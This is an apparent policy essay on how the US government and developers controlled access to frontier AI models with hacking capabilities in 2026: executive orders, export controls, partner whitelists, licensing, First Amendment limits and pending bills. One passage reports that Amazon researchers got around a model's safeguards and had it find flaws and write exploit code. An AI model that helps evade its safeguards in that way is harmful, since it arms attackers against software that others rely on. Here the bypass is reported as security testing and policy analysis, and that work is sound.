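Anthropic replies that large software makers protect many people besides themselves. It later added smaller and less wealthy kinds of organisation, and accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it also announced $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

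OpenAI replies that any applicant, large or small, can get access if it meets objective criteria, and that OpenAI will help pay. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers get priority, starting in the United States. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It also approves every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue and charges them half price.

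Both replies are convincing about who should go first when the aim is to repair widely used software, but less so about competition. Under OpenAI's partner scheme, security companies build its models into their own products, and their customers never use the models directly. This protects organisations without specialists, but it also sends them to companies that OpenAI has chosen. Publishing the terms for becoming a partner would make OpenAI's power to choose easier to accept.

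The subsidies will also run out. A water company that builds its defences around free credits may face a bill in the spring that it can't pay. OpenAI could make the offer more useful by telling recipients now what the service will cost afterwards.

### Nationality as a test of trust

The US government's order of 12 June based access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and even if they worked for Anthropic.

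Such a rule addresses a real danger. A hostile government can pressure its citizens abroad, sometimes by threatening their families, and one well-placed employee could pass on a great deal. Excluding those citizens from the most sensitive work removes one way for that government to get access, but it can still bribe an American or steal an American's password.

The order also treated a British nurse who used Fable 5 for paperwork the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Excluding so many people to stop a few creates the same problem as in the vetting example, on a much larger scale. It can even make Americans less safe. If a German volunteer maintains a program that American hospitals use, denying the volunteer the best tool for finding flaws leaves those hospitals exposed.

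A foreign employee of an approved company may differ from a colleague only in nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. A company could end up having to divide its security team by nationality during an attack. Background checks and limits on each person's access would treat employees more fairly, and would also apply to disloyal Americans.

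#### What other governments did

Foreign governments wanted access from the start. CEPA, a think tank, reported that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency was in "active dialogue" with Anthropic and that the governor of the Bank of England was pressing for access. In early June, Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO was included too.

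The June order disrupted this plan. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some early partners could keep using Mythos for defensive work, while ENISA learned it would no longer get access. When the US government loosened the order two weeks later, it cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

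Yet on 22 June OpenAI announced that over the previous month it had agreed trusted access with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and ENISA. ENISA was therefore trusted with OpenAI's model when it could not use Anthropic's, though both companies are American. The models differed, and the order named only Anthropic's, but ENISA's own trustworthiness had not changed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European governments' impatience in July as the United States decided which of its allies could use the strongest models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected that tighter restrictions would not fully stop such technology from spreading. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the strongest models at hacking, so an ally that waits that long for access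 may face attackers with similar tools before its own defenders have used them.

Anthropic's current rules don't list citizenship as a requirement, and a government's own testing team can apply. But Anthropic reviews the highest tier with the US government, so nationality could still affect those decisions without the applicant knowing. A fairer rule would use nationality as a reason for closer checks on the most sensitive work, and let allied governments vouch for their own hospitals, banks and maintainers. Those governments know these organisations much better than an American company does, and would share the embarrassment if one they vouched for was a front for an attacker.

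## Who decides on access: companies, the executive or the law

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. By July 2026, according to press reports, both Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's approval for their lists of partners. Congress had passed no law giving officials that power. The main candidates to make the final decision on access are the company that built the model, the president's officials, and a regulator that follows a statute and answers to the courts.

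### What each decider knows, and who can overrule it

| | Developer | Executive branch | Regulator under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Shareholders and customers, and courts once harm has happened | Voters, and courts if someone is able to sue | Congress and the courts, usually with published reasons |
| Information | Knows the model best, but few classified threats | Knows classified threats, but relies on developers for access to the model | Whatever the statute lets it demand |
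| Speed | Hours | Hours or days | Weeks or months, unless it has emergency powers |
| Main risk of abuse | Putting profit before safety, or favouring some customers | Rewarding friends and punishing critics | Capture by industry, or refusing too much for fear of blame |

Suppose a company learns that criminals have found a way around its model's safeguards. The company can switch the model off within hours, and officials can order it to. A regulator without emergency powers might have to send a notice and wait for a reply. But if a small developer wants to know why it can't release its model, only the regulator is likely to be required to explain.

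All three of the main bills now in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president would still have influence over it. But a statute would set the grounds for its decisions, and a judge could check whether officials had kept to them.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a scheme with the following steps:

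1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model passes that threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
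4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a developer gives a model to its early users, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, is one of many examples. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The order would let officials start testing on 30 January. If the 30 days came before public release instead, testing would start on 1 April, a month after the banks got the model.

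The difference matters because the order does not limit the time between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could follow the 30-day rule and still keep a model from the public for a year.

Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. The other states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A hospital that officials leave off the partner list therefore can't use the order to challenge the decision, even though the order names rural hospitals among the organisations that agencies should help to get cybersecurity tools.

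#### What the order left open

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that the order provides no new money and leaves officials to define a covered model. A voluntary scheme could also miss important models if a major developer stayed out. A government that stores sensitive details about many companies' models also gives hackers a valuable target.

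The order also does not explain what happens if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, notes that the developer could apparently go ahead. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it for fear it would hold back innovation. According to press reports that the Brennan Center cites, his adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

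A shorter window favours developers if they are free to ignore the result. If they aren't, it may not help them much, because officials who run out of time can ask for more.

### From a voluntary scheme to approved customers

#### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June, for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Executive Order 14409 had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role, and the classified tests did not exist yet.

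According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

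Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, since an attacker could have used a less restricted model instead.

Anthropic wanted its product back, but some outsiders agreed with it. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, before and after the company improved them. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not share, but withholding it would keep the company from fixing the problem.

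On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring only the model with fewer safeguards makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted any safeguard. A department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) presented the two weeks of talks as diligent work to protect both security and American leadership in AI.

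The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised:

- earlier access for government testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
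- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and most of it sounds useful, but it goes far beyond fixing one bypass. A company whose best product is offline is in a poor position to refuse anything officials ask for.

#### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but began with a limited preview at the administration's request. About 20 customers got access at first, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving them one by one. The article called this the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list.

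OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. The release came on 9 July, after 13 days.

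It is hard to tell whether the delay was worthwhile. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Sol also failed the British Zero Energy test that the Astra models later passed. Officials could not have known that in June, and OpenAI warned that tests can't cover every way of using a model. Thirteen days is a short time to wait if the extra testing found a serious problem, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did.

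#### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that officials did this through a programme called Gold Eagle, in which the White House said participation was voluntary. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers and the government to choose partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, a government veto had replaced joint selection within seven weeks of the order.

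Companies wanted to join the White House's AI whitelist but did not know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

The framework the order called for might have clarified this, but officials showed it to companies in August without publishing it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

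On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, which the policy nonprofit ARI (2026) posted, they accepted that officials might need to withhold parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. The White House accord of September did not answer these questions, because it deals with safety controls inside companies and not with who gets access. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's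 current approach.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under licensing, a company may not release a model without prior government approval. An informal arrangement comes close to licensing if companies wait for approval, officials can refuse it, and a company that releases a model without it can expect to be punished.

People with very different politics think the American arrangement meets this description. *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, makes the same case at more length.

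GPT-5.6 fits the description best. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, officials approved its customers, and the public got the model a day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light". The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the company may have agreed with officials that a short preview was prudent. But OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the best path to a wide release, and a licence applicant would give the same reason.

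Fable 5 fits the comparison with licensing less well. Anthropic released it without waiting for permission, and the government intervened afterwards, which is more like recalling a faulty car than licensing a new one. For the next 18 days, though, export controls required Anthropic to have a licence to give foreign nationals access.

The White House can point out that a clause in its order disclaims licensing and that developers have published open-weight models without asking anyone. A company can still legally decline to take part, although the Brennan Center thinks developers know they could face legal and financial backlash for refusing.

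In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The clearest test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be for a large developer to decline a request and release its model on schedule, which OpenAI did not try in June.

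On balance, the arrangement worked like licensing for the two largest American developers that summer, and much less so for everyone else. But licensing is tolerable for applicants mainly because meeting the published conditions entitles them to a licence, as with driving, and this arrangement offered no such entitlement. FAI complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the conditions for releasing a frontier model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI disliked this case-by-case approach and were pressing officials to write the process down.

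### Political favouritism and emergency powers

The Center for American Progress gives an example of how a secret list could go wrong. Before an election, officials could decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. One party would then have the latest models for its campaign, and the other might never find out.

Nobody has shown that this happened. It would also be harder than it sounds, since the developer would have to cooperate and its employees might talk. The excluded party could still buy a model a few months older. But officials could easily present a political favour as cyber defence, because party committees do need better security. Russian hackers stole the Democrats' emails in 2016.

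The same article describes a hypothetical president who delays one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. This seems the more likely of the two abuses, because a delay of a few weeks can be worth a great deal of money and officials can always give a plausible technical reason for it. Publishing the partner list and the date of each decision would expose much of this favoritism. If some names had to stay secret, officials could show them to members of both parties in Congress.

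Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors one of the bills described below, summed up the complaint in June as "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration answered that it was working with the companies on a fast-moving problem. That answer has some merit, because Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and waiting for one would have left nobody in government able to act.

#### When to act before the facts are in

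The best argument for letting the executive restrict models is that some dangers require action before a hearing can be held. Suppose officials receive a report that a way around a model's safeguards might let criminals attack power companies. If the report is right, the attacks would cost $1 billion a day, while taking the model offline would cost its users $20 million a day.

If there is a 10% chance that the report is right, leaving the model online has an expected cost of $100 million a day, five times the cost of switching it off. Officials should order the shutdown at once, even though the report is probably wrong. Suppose tests three days later show that older models can do the same thing, and the chance that this model adds to the danger falls to 1%. The expected cost of leaving it online is then $10 million a day, half the cost of the shutdown, and officials should lift the order.

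These figures are invented, but they show why a reasonable emergency order can become unreasonable within days. An emergency power should lapse quickly unless officials produce new evidence. The June order might have been defensible for a weekend, but 18 days is much harder to defend if Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report.

Even critics of the administration accept some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI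 Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Officials would also need a standard for when to act. Anthropic is drafting one for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on the first criterion. The criteria seem sensible, and a law could borrow them, but the government should decide what score justifies an order, because otherwise the companies would set the threshold for restricting their own products.

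### Speech and prior restraint

A rule that forbids publishing something without official permission is a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of such rules than of almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban.

The encryption cases of the 1990s do not settle how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer could argue that it shapes a model's answers much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that users have their own right to receive information. The government could answer that it is restricting a tool for breaking into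 servers, regardless of the text it produces.

Courts would probably distinguish between the conditions that officials attach. Requiring a developer to block help with hacking resembles a safety rule, whereas requiring it to change what a model tells people about immigration would be an attempt to control opinion. Judges would have little difficulty striking down the second requirement if they heard about it, but the Center for American Progress worries that they might not hear about it, because officials could make such demands in secret.

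Courts can review a scheme even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. An AI developer could make a similar argument about an official request backed by a threat. It would be awkward for OpenAI to do so, because it has publicly described its own cooperation as voluntary.

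Congress could draw on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed approval in advance only if the board decided quickly, went to court itself to defend a ban, and got a prompt ruling from a judge. Nobody knows whether the same conditions would apply to AI models, but a law that met them would be easier to defend in court.

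Export controls fall far short of them. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging government agencies in court. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, but the June controls lasted only 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a decision. If officials can impose a restriction, extract promises and lift it before a judge rules, the courts will have little chance to set limits for the next one.

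### Three bills before Congress

Three bills would replace these improvised decisions with a statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

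| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How officials could stop a model | The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous | No advanced model could come out without approval | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
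| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | Introduced, with no Republican sponsor | Revised, with no Republican sponsor |

Only the MONITOR Act is licensing in the full sense. In practice, requiring approval differs from having a power to block when the regulator falls behind. Suppose ten models are ready and the regulator has time to review six. The other four must wait if every model needs approval, even if they are harmless, but they may be released unreviewed if officials can only block, even if one is dangerous. The choice would matter less if the regulator were well staffed, but the Commerce Department's testing centre is still small.

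The bills also differ on whether government evaluators or independent organisations should run the tests. The White House could pressure government evaluators, while independent organisations may depend on developers' fees. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover risks that arise before any customer has access.

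Beyond access, the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would let the testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models gain capabilities and to maintain a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

#### Appeals and timing

The power to block a model has received more attention than the right to challenge the decision. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process, civil penalties, and emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but does not describe how a company would appeal.

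The right to appeal matters most under the MONITOR Act, because a regulator that must approve each release can block one by doing nothing. A useful appeal would need a deadline for the first decision, written reasons, and a judge who can see the classified evidence. Users should also be able to appeal, since a hospital that loses access to a model while repairing its systems may have more at stake than the developer.

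Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. But the commerce secretary would get the emergency power to halt models almost immediately. For well over a year, the secretary could stop a model without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. This would be much like the situation in June 2026, except that a statute would authorize it. Congress could reduce the problem by making early emergency orders expire within a few days unless a court extended them.

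None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act in November. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump could still veto a bill. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill H.R. 9925, had Republican support. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as a possible first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not joined the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

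#### What Anthropic wants from the law

Anthropic's position has been unclear. In June the company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

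At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed something more demanding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay calls for a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. This is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the leaked draft. A company can change its mind for good reasons, and a discussion draft is not a final position. Still, legislators would do well to judge Anthropic by the bills it lobbies for, because it is very easy for a company to endorse general principles.

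### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, to January, but still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

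The pause shows that a developer can act before a model's release better than anyone else can. Anthropic knows how often its filters fail, and it could use that knowledge before a new model reached the public, without a statute or a classified letter. In June, by contrast, millions of people lost a model they were already using.

But Anthropic also decides when the filters are good enough, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. The pause covers only general release, so the company could still offer a new model to selected customers. A bank might then get the model months before a small security firm, for reasons neither can challenge. If a government made that choice, the small firm could at least complain to its representative in Congress.

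The pause does not bind OpenAI or Google either, so its benefit depends on what they do. In the essay, Amodei expects some competitors to follow in a "Race to the Top". Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt. Competitors would find it much harder to hold back a product that is ready to sell, and a few days are too short to see whether they will.

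The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, as criticism mounted from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if investors do favor caution, Anthropic's rivals have one less reason to avoid it.

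Outsiders could judge the pause more easily if Anthropic published the test its filters must pass and let an independent evaluator run it. The company would still decide alone, but everyone else could see whether it had kept to its own rule.
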